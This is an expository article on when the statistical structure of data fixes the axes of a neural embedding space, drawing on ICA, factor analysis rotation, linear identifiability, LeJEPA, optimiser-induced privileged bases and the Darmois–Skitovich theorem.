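# When data fix the axes of an embedding space: the identifiability of concepts from statistical structure

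## Embedding spaces, concept directions and the choice of axes

An embedding is the vector that a trained neural network assigns to an input, either at its output or at an inner layer. A photograph, for example, becomes a list of several hundred numbers. The later parts of the network receive only that list, so it must contain whatever they use from the photograph. Interpretability researchers try to find where in the list this information is. Much of their work looks for concepts, properties that a person can recognise and name, such as a dark background or the French language. They often expect each concept to lie along a straight line in the embedding space.

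A vector space does not come with one natural set of axes, however. We can usually rotate the axes and describe the same embeddings equally well in the new coordinates. If the coordinates are arbitrary, any explanation that interprets them one by one is arbitrary too. Under certain conditions, though, the distribution of the data does fix one set of axes. Statisticians worked out these conditions for independent component analysis (ICA), a signal-processing method for finding the linear coordinates of a data set that are as independent of one another as possible.

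### What it means for a concept to be a direction

The best-known case comes from word embeddings. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", so adding the same vector to either male word gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, think this 2013 finding probably did much to popularize the idea. They also report that the evidence was uneven. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored 75% on analogy tests of this sort but below 30% on a larger test.

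The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version, that every feature a network uses lies along a direction, is false because some language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version holds only that some features lie along directions. Many examples support it, though Lee and colleagues complain that it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it.

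Researchers use concept directions both to interpret a network and to change its behaviour. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), if an embedding projects strongly onto a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the input strongly involves the bridge. Researchers at Anthropic found such a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model's text drifted towards the subject of the bridge.

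The property that has its own direction may not be the one a person would think of first. One experiment in Lee and colleagues' survey used a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property off an embedding, distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

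### A traffic light at night

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) starts from an image classifier's mistake. A ResNet50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection labelled a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. A conceptual explanation splits the score of each label into contributions from concepts, and here a concept for darkness contributed heavily to the wrong label. Most other pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, so the classifier had picked up a spurious correlation between darkness and the label.

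The original explanation used single neurons of the last layer as its concepts. The neuron that responds to dark images had an activation of 1.92 and weights of 0.24 for "jack-o'-lantern" and 0.15 for "traffic light", so it contributed 0.46 and 0.29 to their scores. When the contributions of the three top concepts listed for each label are summed, "jack-o'-lantern" leads by 0.86 to 0.80. Without the dark-image neuron, "traffic light" leads by 0.52 to 0.40. Three neurons are far from the whole score, so this is only a sketch, but it shows how much an explanation can depend on one axis.

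Now suppose the axis had mixed darkness with round shape. The classifier, its total score and its mistake would be the same, because rotating the embeddings and weights together leaves their product unchanged. Only the split into contributions would differ. The explanation for the mistake would be something like "dark-and-round", and an engineer could not tell whether to collect more examples of pumpkins in daylight or of round things that are not pumpkins.

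### The model: e = Dz

Leemann and colleagues turn this worry into a precise problem. Suppose that K hidden numbers, z = (z₁, …, z_K), determine each image. These are the factors (the paper's own word is "components"). An unknown process generates the image from the factors, and the trained network then maps the image to an embedding e with K coordinates. The central assumption is that the whole chain from factors to embedding is linear:

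e = Dz,

where D is an unknown K × K matrix of full rank, so that no information about the factors gets lost on the way. Whether the factors are also concepts that a person could name is a further assumption, and nothing in the equation supplies it.

An interpretability method receives e alone and returns a matrix M, each row of which computes one new coordinate. The method succeeds if

Me = PSz for every z.

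Here P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the factors, and S is a diagonal matrix with nonzero diagonal entries, which only rescales them and may flip their signs. Each new coordinate is therefore a single factor multiplied by a nonzero constant, and the coordinates may be in any order.

At best, the factors can be identified up to their order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) explain in *Independent Component Analysis* that doubling a factor while halving the matching column of D leaves every embedding unchanged, as does reordering the factors and columns together. The usual convention is to give each factor a variance of one, which leaves their order and sign undetermined, an ambiguity known as a signed permutation. This ambiguity is harmless. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, give the example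 of an object's horizontal position, which could equally run from left to right or from right to left.

A made-up example with two factors will serve for the rest of the section. Let z₁ be darkness and z₂ roundness, and let

e₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ + 2z₂.

A dark image with z = (1, 0) and a very round one with z = (0, 2) both have e₁ = 2, so the first raw coordinate does not measure darkness. The combination (2e₁ − e₂)/3 equals z₁ exactly, and (2e₂ − e₁)/3 equals z₂. The coefficients of these two combinations are the rows of a successful M.

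The example also shows that the word "direction" is ambiguous. When an image gets darker, its embedding moves along (2, 1), the first column of D. To read off how dark the image is, we project its embedding onto (2, −1), the first row of M up to scale. These two vectors are 53 degrees apart. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two kinds of vector also transform differently when the axes change. If a matrix A transforms the embeddings, a displacement v becomes Av, while a read-out vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so both kinds of vector transform in the same way. This is one good reason to reduce the problem to a rotation before solving it.

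### Identifiability, estimation and interpretability

Since D has full rank, its inverse is always a correct M. Finding it from e alone is difficult because D and z are both unknown. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, compares the task to recovering a and b from their product. For any invertible matrix B, the pair DB⁻¹ and Bz gives the same embeddings as D and z, so only further assumptions about z can narrow the choice among such pairs.

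A model is identifiable if different values of its unknowns always produce different distributions of the data, apart from a stated set of harmless changes. For e = Dz, the harmless changes are to the order, sign and scale of the entries of z, with matching changes to the columns of D. Identifiability does not depend on the amount of data, because if two matrices D that differ in other ways produce the same distribution of embeddings, even unlimited data cannot distinguish them.

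Estimation concerns how close an algorithm gets to the right answer with the images available. It can fail even when the model is identifiable. Shlens warns that the search for independent coordinates can get stuck in local minima, and that estimates of entropy, which the search often minimises, can be severely biased in finite samples.

Interpretability is a different matter because it depends on people. In the traffic light example, the dark neuron's original label was "candles, burning, flame, fire". Leemann and colleagues saw that the neuron activates for very dark images and simplified the label to "darkness" for their illustration. The axis was the same under both names, and no theorem about M could have shown which name to use.

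### Rotation, whitening, independence and kurtosis

The singular value decomposition factors any matrix as UΣVᵀ, which applies a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then a second rotation. For the example matrix D, the first rotation turns the plane by 45 degrees so that the diagonal (1, 1) lies along an axis. The stretch multiplies lengths by 3 along that axis and by 1 along the other, and the second rotation turns the plane back.

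Analysts do not know D, so they decompose the table of embeddings, with one row per image and the mean subtracted. The table's singular vectors are the directions along which the embeddings vary most and least. Suppose that darkness and roundness are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Then e₁ and e₂ each have variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The variance is largest along (1, 1), at 9, and smallest along (1, −1), at 1. Neither direction is a column of D or a row of M. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of methods for CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in one shared space. They argue that nothing in the decomposition makes the singular vectors match concepts that people can interpret.

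Whitening goes one step further. It projects the embeddings onto these directions and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation, which leaves coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance one. In the example they are

w₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/(3√2) = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Whitening removes the stretch but leaves a 45-degree rotation (with a flip), so each whitened coordinate is still an equal blend of darkness and roundness. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls whitening "only half ICA". The other half is a rotation, which has K(K − 1)/2 free angles in K dimensions. That is one angle in two dimensions and 130,816 angles for an embedding with 512 coordinates.

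Correlation cannot determine those angles, because whitened coordinates stay uncorrelated under any rotation. Independence is a stronger condition. Two variables are uncorrelated if there is no linear trend between them, and independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate the difference with four equally likely points: (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, since whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. Rotating the points by 45 degrees makes them the corners of an upright square. The coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are now also independent, since each takes one of two equally likely values regardless of the other.

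Kurtosis is the simplest way to measure such differences without drawing a plot. The excess kurtosis of a variable is the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean, divided by the square of its variance, minus 3. Subtracting 3 makes it zero for a Gaussian, the bell curve. It is −1.2 for a uniform distribution and +3 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. A variable with positive excess kurtosis is called leptokurtic. A concept that is absent from most images and strong in a few would be an example.

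Kurtosis changes as the axes turn. Hyvärinen and Oja give two rules for the unnormalised version, which coincides with excess kurtosis when the variance is one: it adds up over independent variables, and multiplying a variable by α multiplies it by α⁴. For two independent factors with variance one and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, it follows that a coordinate at an angle θ to the first factor has excess kurtosis

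κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ.

If darkness and roundness both follow a Laplace distribution, the excess kurtosis equals 3 along either factor and only 1.5 halfway between them, which is where whitening left the axes. Someone who didn't know D could find the factors by rotating the axes until the kurtosis stopped rising. With two Gaussian factors, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle. The cloud of points is then perfectly round, so no choice of axes stands out. Cardoso (2003) explains in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* that, in general, independence requires more than a lack of correlation, so it involves the non-Gaussianity of the data.

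Real embeddings can look like either case. Zhao and colleagues plotted CLIP embeddings on two rotated coordinates. The embeddings of pure noise images formed a round cloud, while those of ImageNet photographs formed streaks running out from the centre.

### Consistent axes and correct axes

Streaks suggest that some rotations fit the data better than others, but they don't show what the best rotation would achieve. Nelson and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. A representation is statistically identifiable if separate training runs produce the same one, up to a stated set of changes. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the factors that generated the data, again up to a stated set of changes. Structural identifiability is harder to achieve, because every run could produce the same incorrect mixture of those factors.

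The hope behind this approach, as Zhao and colleagues put it, is that given enough statistical structure in the embeddings, there is a unique rotation, up to the order of the axes, that aligns with interpretable concepts. Mathematics can settle whether the rotation is unique, but not whether people find its axes meaningful. The first step is therefore to establish what conditions the data must meet for the rotation to be unique.

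## Why good fit and training leave the rotation open

Psychologists met this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) described a study in which he asked 1,300 people to think of someone they knew well and underline every adjective that fitted, from a list of sixty describing personality. He calculated the 1,770 correlations between pairs of adjectives and found that five underlying factors were enough to account for them. His technique, factor analysis, explains many measured variables as weighted sums of a few hidden ones.

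### Thurstone's axes and the statisticians' protest

Thurstone pictured each adjective as a point on a sphere, with the correlation between two adjectives equal to the cosine of the angle between their points. Rotating the axes changes the points' coordinates but not the angles between them. He therefore conceded that the position of the axes was arbitrary, and that the factors were to that extent "without fundamental psychological significance". He put more trust in clusters, such as "friendly", "congenial", "broad-minded", "generous" and "cheerful", which stay close together wherever the axes are placed. Still, he hoped psychologists would eventually find the position of the axes that matched independent genetic elements.

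Thurstone later proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the most zeros in the table of factors, and called the result "simple structure". He reasoned that if the factors are real mental abilities, most tests should draw on only some of them. He wrote that he had not expected such a plausible idea to meet with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Rohe and Zeng (2020) trace the quarrel in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*.

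The statisticians had a good argument, which Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, set out precisely. Their model is e = Dz with an error term added:

e = Dz + u.

In their setting e holds a person's test scores and z the person's mental factors, which are uncorrelated and have variance one. The errors u are independent of the factors and uncorrelated with one another, so their covariance matrix Σ is diagonal. The covariance matrix of the scores is then

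Cov(e) = DDᵀ + Σ.

Now take any rotation O, and replace D by DO and z by Oᵀz. The scores stay the same, because (DO)(Oᵀz) = Dz. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance one, and the covariance matrix comes out as before:

(DO)(DO)ᵀ + Σ = DOOᵀDᵀ + Σ = DDᵀ + Σ.

The darkness and roundness example shows how different two such solutions can look. It had e₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ + 2z₂, with no error term. Taking the whitened coordinates as the factors gives a rival model,

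e₁ = (3a + b)/√2 and e₂ = (3a − b)/√2,

where a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Both models imply variances of 5 and a covariance of 4. An analyst with the first model would report one factor for darkness and one for roundness. An analyst with the second would report a strong factor for "dark and round" and a weak one for "darker than it is round", and the covariances could not settle which of them was right.

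If the factors and errors are Gaussian, nothing else in the data can distinguish the two models either. The mean and covariance matrix completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so both models produce the same distribution of scores, and their likelihoods are equal on every data set, however large.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give two ways to see this. One is to count equations. Without the error term, D has K² unknown entries, but a K × K covariance matrix has only K(K + 1)/2 distinct ones. The shortfall is K(K − 1)/2, exactly the number of free angles in a rotation. The other is to look at the density of K independent Gaussian factors with mean zero and variance one,

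p(z) = (2π)^(−K/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2).

It depends on z only through its length ‖z‖, and a rotation preserves lengths.

Anderson and Rubin wrote that the equivalence holds if the factors are normal "or if we only consider second-order moments", that is, variances and covariances. It therefore doesn't cover analyses of non-Gaussian factors that use more than variances and covariances. They considered the usual mathematical conventions for choosing D, such as requiring a triangle of zeros in it, more or less arbitrary and without psychological meaning. They thought Thurstone's simple structure might have intrinsic meaning, but that it was extremely difficult to study whether his conditions were enough to fix the axes.

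Rohe and Zeng quote several textbooks that repeat the equivalence result but still recommend rotation, because it so often makes the factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng argue that this happens because the factors in such cases are not Gaussian, so rotation can recover them.

### The same freedom in a trained network

A neural network might seem better placed than factor analysis, since it learns from a demanding task rather than from a table of correlations. But for a large family of models the task leaves even more freedom. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, describe the family. One function f turns the input x into an embedding f(x) with M coordinates. A second function g assigns a vector g(y) to each possible output y, such as a class label or the next word. The probability of y is

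p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the candidate outputs y′. Ordinary image classifiers have this form, and so do the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The embedding affects the prediction only through inner products. Suppose we replace f(x) by Af(x) and g(y) by A⁻ᵀg(y), for any invertible matrix A. Then

(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y).

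Every probability stays the same, and so does the loss on every example. The vectors g(y) are read-out vectors, so they transform by the inverse transpose of A. Since A can stretch and shear as well as rotate, the loss does not fix the angles between embeddings, whereas the angles between Thurstone's clusters were fixed.

Could two networks with the same predictions differ in some wilder way? Under one condition they cannot. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate the result, known as linear identifiability. If two models (f, g) and (f′, g′) give the same probabilities for every input and output, and the first satisfies a diversity condition, then

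f(x) = Af′(x)

for some invertible matrix A. The vectors g and g′ are related by A⁻ᵀ, once we subtract from each the vector of one fixed reference output y₀. The subtraction is needed because adding the same vector to every g(y) changes no probability.

The proof takes only a few lines. Divide the probability of an output y by that of y₀ and take the logarithm. The denominators cancel, which leaves

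log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. We choose M outputs whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. If L′ is the matching matrix for the other model, the M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x). The matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is the A of the theorem, and it is the same for every input.

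The diversity condition guarantees that L has an inverse. In Nielsen and colleagues' version, both the embeddings and the output vectors must span the whole space after a reference vector is subtracted from each. That takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and far fewer coordinates. The ResNet50 in the traffic light example does not, because its last layer has 2,048 coordinates and ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. The differences between its class vectors therefore span at most 999 dimensions, and two such networks could differ in any way in the remaining directions and still make the same predictions.

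Roeder and colleagues illustrate the theorem by training a small word-embedding model twice on the same text. The two sets of two-dimensional embeddings looked different, but a linear map fitted afterwards nearly aligned them. However, the theorem requires exactly equal predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that models with nearly equal predictions can have embeddings that no linear map relates.

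The theorem's "up to a linear map" cannot be strengthened, because every invertible A gives a model with the same predictions. The predictions therefore contain no information about which A we have. Whitening both sets of embeddings would narrow the choice to a rotation, but that is the analyst's convention, and the predictions still would not determine the rotation. The theorem also compares two networks with each other, not with the factors behind the data. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, it is a result about statistical identifiability.

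### LeJEPA and the Gaussian world

To connect embeddings with factors, we need assumptions about how the world produces the data. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) make such assumptions in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* and prove how much of the world the LeJEPA training method recovers. LeJEPA trains an encoder on pairs of related views, such as two nearby frames of a video. One part of its loss pulls the embeddings of the two views together. The other part pushes the distribution of embeddings towards a Gaussian with uncorrelated coordinates of variance one, which stops the encoder from mapping everything to one point.

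In the world of their first theorem, N independent Gaussian factors z generate the first view through an unknown process that may be highly nonlinear. The factors then drift a little and generate the second view:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Let h(z) be the embedding of the data that the factors z generate. If the embeddings have exactly the target Gaussian distribution, the average squared distance between the two embeddings is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. It reaches this minimum only when

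h(z) = Qz for some rotation Q.

The best encoder thus undoes the nonlinear process completely and recovers the factors up to a rotation. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard background lemmas.

Gaussian factors help because any nonlinear part of the embedding lowers the correlation between the two views. Since the variances are fixed, bringing the views together means making each coordinate of the embedding as correlated as possible between them. Each coordinate splits into parts that are linear, quadratic, cubic and so on in the factors, and their shares of the variance add up to one. With Gaussian factors, the linear part has a correlation of ρ between the views, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so a coordinate whose variance is 80% linear and 20% cubic has a correlation of only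 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.729, or about 0.87. The encoder therefore does best when every coordinate is linear in the factors.

The same calculation shows why the loss doesn't determine the rotation. The blend (z₁ + z₂)/√2 is as linear as z₁ and has the same correlation of 0.9 between the views, so the loss, which penalises nonlinearity, doesn't penalise this mixing. Rotating all the embeddings together preserves the distance between every pair of views and leaves the round Gaussian distribution unchanged, so neither part of the loss changes.

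One of the paper's test cases turns each point of a Gaussian cloud about the centre by an angle that grows with the point's distance from the centre. This winds the cloud's contents into a spiral but keeps their distribution Gaussian, so the part of the loss that sets a Gaussian target does not rise. The other part does rise, because the spiral moves related views farther apart, whereas a rigid rotation raises neither part.

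The second theorem shows that every best encoder can be linear in the factors only if the factors are Gaussian. It covers a wider class of worlds, in which the factors are independent, both views have the same distribution, and each factor changes by a deterministic step plus independent noise. It also requires less of the embeddings, which need only be whitened. The feature of a factor that is most predictable from one view to the next either always increases or always decreases with the factor, but it is linear only if the factor is Gaussian.

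The experiments agree with both theorems. In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, a linear map from the embeddings explained more than 99.9% of the factors' variance. When Klindt and colleagues varied the factors' distribution from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform, recovery was best when it was Gaussian. They also trained encoders on images of a robot arm with two joints. With Gaussian joint angles, the explained share of variance reached 95%. With angles from a trained control policy, it was about 80% for each joint in the best setting and near zero for one joint in the worst. This comparison doesn't isolate the Gaussian assumption, because the policy's movements violated several other assumptions too. All these scores measure how well a linear map can recover the factors, so each axis could blend every factor even if the score were perfect.

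Klindt and colleagues remark that their result reverses the situation in linear ICA, where the Gaussian is the one distribution that makes it impossible to separate the factors. In their result, the Gaussian makes recovery possible. The two results are compatible because they concern different steps. The Gaussian helps remove nonlinear distortion, but the factors' axes then can't be identified within the linear space that remains. LeJEPA's training pushes the embeddings towards a round Gaussian cloud whatever the distribution of the factors, so if it succeeded completely, a later search for non-Gaussian axes would find nothing. The paper's own encoder for ImageNet photographs met the Gaussian target only approximately, so some non-Gaussian structure may survive in practice.

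Planning does not always require the axes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner using the rotated factors finds the same best actions at the same cost, provided that the costs do not depend on the rotation, as when the task is to reach a goal by the shortest path. An interpretability researcher who wants to name single coordinates does need the axes.

### Do networks have preferred coordinates anyway?

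Real networks do not treat all rotations alike, because many layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to (1, −1), it gives (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0). The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the result has length √2. Rotations preserve length, so we cannot in general rotate the input of a ReLU and undo the rotation in the next layer.

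The objection is right for coordinates next to such a function. The neurons in the traffic light example are averages of ReLU outputs, so they can never be negative, and most changes of axes would make some of them negative. The argument from inner products relies on the network being able to produce Af as easily as f, which it cannot do here.

Other embeddings have no such function beside them. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Each read and write applies a general linear map, so we can rotate the stream and adjust those maps to compensate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, therefore expected no coordinate to stand out. But Tim Dettmers had already found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the paper's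 own 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

Elhage and colleagues tested for preferred coordinates by measuring kurtosis across the 1,280 coordinates of a single token's vector, whereas ICA measures it along one axis across many inputs. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates would look like draws from a Gaussian and their excess kurtosis would be near zero. The measured excess kurtosis was far above zero, and it dropped almost exactly to zero when they rotated the vectors at random.

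They then looked for the cause of the outliers. A normalisation step in the transformer depends slightly on the axes, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with one that does not. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, because a trained model worked almost as well after a random rotation. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations rather than in the stream. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser that trained the model.

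Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that this breaks the rotational symmetry because the estimate squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring then rotating gives a different result from rotating then squaring. Only reorderings and sign changes of the coordinates leave Adam's path unaffected. Plain gradient descent and Muon, a newer optimiser, do not depend on the choice of axes.

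Singh tested this on pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. Both networks in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had certain weights rotated inside each attention head. Both then saw the same data in the same order. Under gradient descent they remained equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end they differed by 56% in a product of weight matrices that such rotations cannot change. The training procedure can therefore depend on the choice of axes even when the loss does not.

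The effect of rotation on Adam's performance varies between models. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained a ResNet-50 about equally well after the parameter space was rotated, but trained a transformer less well than it did without rotation, most noticeably when the rotation affected the layers that compute attention values.

None of this shows that the preferred coordinates are concepts. A ReLU favors using the network's coordinates separately, and one neuron responded to very dark images. But no theorem here guarantees that each neuron represents one concept, so each has to be checked individually. The evidence that Adam's coordinates are concepts is even weaker. Those coordinates come from how the weights are stored, which is fixed before training. When a random rotation separated the layers' coordinates from the stream's in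 Elhage and colleagues' experiment, the heavy tails followed the layers' coordinates. Elhage and colleagues did not establish what the outlier coordinates represent.

We can tell such axes from axes that the data fix by rotating a finished set of embeddings. The storage coordinates stay where they were, so the outliers no longer line up with them. But a streak in the cloud of points turns with the cloud, and an analyst who knew nothing of the original coordinates could still find it.

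## How independence and non-Gaussianity single out one rotation

In the running example, suppose that darkness and roundness are independent and that each has a Laplace distribution with variance one. The density of images at a point z = (z₁, z₂) is then proportional to

exp(−√2(|z₁| + |z₂|)).

At a distance of 3 from the centre, the density is almost six times as high on an axis, at (3, 0), as on the diagonal, at (2.12, 2.12). An image is more likely to be extreme in one factor than fairly extreme in both, so the cloud has streaks along its axes. If both factors are Gaussian, the density is the same at both points.

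An analyst sees the embeddings e = Dz, not the factors. In the embeddings, the streaks run along the columns of D, (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are only 37 degrees apart. Whitening makes the streaks perpendicular again but leaves them at 45 degrees to the new axes. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, plot such clouds with 1,000 points each. Two uniform factors fill a square, which is tilted after whitening, and it is obvious how to turn it upright. Two Gaussian factors give a round cloud, so the plot doesn't show which rotation to apply.

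### Maxwell's theorem

If the coordinates of a random vector are independent, and every rotation leaves its distribution unchanged, then the coordinates are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variances. John Herschel proved this in 1850, and James Clerk Maxwell used it ten years later in his theory of gases, so it is now called Maxwell's theorem.

The proof is short if we assume a continuous, positive density. A rotation by 90 degrees swaps the two axes, so both coordinates have the same density p. The points (a, b) and (√(a² + b²), 0) are equally far from the centre, so the cloud is equally dense at both:

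p(a) p(b) = p(√(a² + b²)) p(0).

If L(a²) denotes log p(a) − log p(0), then taking logarithms gives L(a²) + L(b²) = L(a² + b²). The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are straight lines through the origin. Hence log p(a) = log p(0) − ca² for some constant c, so p is a Gaussian density.

It follows that independent non-Gaussian factors never produce a perfectly round cloud, so some rotations must change the distribution. This isn't enough to single out one set of axes, because Maxwell's theorem doesn't rule out that a rotation by, say, 30 degrees changes the distribution and still gives independent coordinates. We would then have two candidate sets of axes and no way to choose between them.

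### Two factors and the fourth-order cumulant

To rule this out for two factors, let z₁ and z₂ be independent with mean zero, variance one and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂. Rotate them by an angle θ:

y₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ and y₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ.

The outputs y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated at every angle, so we need a statistic other than correlation to tell the angles apart. A fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four variables minus the value it would have if the variables were Gaussian with the same covariances. When all four are the same variable, with variance one, the cumulant is that variable's excess kurtosis. Using y₁ twice and y₂ twice gives the cross-cumulant E[y₁²y₂²] − 1, where E stands for the average. If y₁ and y₂ are independent, E[y₁²y₂²] is the product of their variances, which is 1, so the cross-cumulant is zero.

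Multiplying out the powers gives

E[y₁²y₂²] − 1 = (κ₁ + κ₂) sin²θ cos²θ.

For two Laplace factors, κ₁ and κ₂ are both 3. The cross-cumulant is 0 when the axes match the factors, 0.375 when they are off by 15 degrees, and 1.5 when they are off by 45 degrees, as they were after whitening. At 45 degrees the two outputs are uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of 0.43. A very dark image lies far out on a streak halfway between the two axes, so both outputs are large. For two uniform factors, the cross-cumulant at 45 degrees is −0.6, because a point near a corner of the tilted square has one large coordinate and one small one.

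The formula fails to detect mixing if κ₂ = −κ₁. In that case a second cumulant, with y₁ three times and y₂ once, gives the mixing away:

E[y₁³y₂] = (κ₂ sin²θ − κ₁ cos²θ) sin θ cos θ.

If κ₂ = −κ₁, this equals −κ₁ sin θ cos θ. So if either factor has nonzero excess kurtosis, at least one of the two cumulants is nonzero whenever sin θ and cos θ are both nonzero. The outputs can then be independent only if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and such rotations at most reorder the factors and change their signs.

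There is also a conservation law at work. The quantity

κ(y₁)² + κ(y₂)² + 4E[y₁³y₂]² + 6(E[y₁²y₂²] − 1)² + 4E[y₁y₂³]²

is the same at every angle. For the Laplace factors it is always 18: all of it comes from the two kurtoses on the correct axes, but only 4.5 of it at 45 degrees. A rotation that makes the single coordinates less Gaussian must therefore make them less dependent on one another, as far as fourth-order cumulants can measure. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, derived his criteria for the search by expanding mutual information, a general measure of dependence, in cumulants of increasing order. The older Varimax criterion also uses fourth powers of the coordinates to choose a rotation.

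Kurtosis cannot always identify the rotation. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each has variance one and excess kurtosis zero. Two independent factors of this kind put every image on one of nine points in a square grid. The grid's orientation is easy to see, but the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle. Hyvärinen and Oja consider non-Gaussian variables with zero kurtosis very rare, so this is a minor problem in practice, but a general theorem has to use the whole distribution.

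The proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues does so, and for two factors it fits in a few lines. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the logarithms of the factors' densities, and assume that they have continuous second derivatives. The logarithm of the joint density of the outputs is

ℓ₁(y₁ cos θ − y₂ sin θ) + ℓ₂(y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ).

If the outputs are independent, this must split into a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so differentiating it once by y₁ and once by y₂ must give zero. The result of doing so is

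(ℓ₂″(z₂) − ℓ₁″(z₁)) sin θ cos θ = 0.

If the rotation mixes the factors, then ℓ₁″(z₁) = ℓ₂″(z₂) for all z₁ and z₂. We can vary z₁ while holding z₂ fixed, so both second derivatives must be constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both factors are Gaussian. The Laplace density has a sharp corner at zero, so it doesn't meet the smoothness assumption. But Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the same proof works with characteristic functions (the Fourier transforms of the densities), which are smooth for the Laplace distribution.

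### From Darmois and Skitovich to Comon

With hundreds of factors, each output may blend many of them, and one could imagine the dependences cancelling out. Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich independently proved in 1953 that they cannot. Let u₁, …, u_N be independent variables and form two weighted sums,

v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N and v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N.

If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every u_i for which a_i and b_i are both nonzero is Gaussian or constant.

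Pavan and Miranda outline the proof. Let ψ_i be the logarithm of the characteristic function of u_i, and let ψ_v₁ and ψ_v₂ be the same for the two sums. Since the u_i are independent of one another, and v₁ is independent of v₂,

ψ_v₁(s) + ψ_v₂(t) = ψ₁(a₁s + b₁t) + … + ψ_N(a_N s + b_N t)

for all s and t. The left side has no term in which s and t interact, so the interactions on the right must cancel. This can happen only if the functions ψ_i of the shared variables are polynomials, and by a theorem of Marcinkiewicz the only random variables with a polynomial ψ are Gaussian or constant. Variables that enter both sums in the same proportion need separate treatment. The proof merges them into one variable, shows that the merged variable is Gaussian or constant, and then uses a 1936 theorem of Cramér: a sum of finitely many independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if each of them is Gaussian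 or constant.

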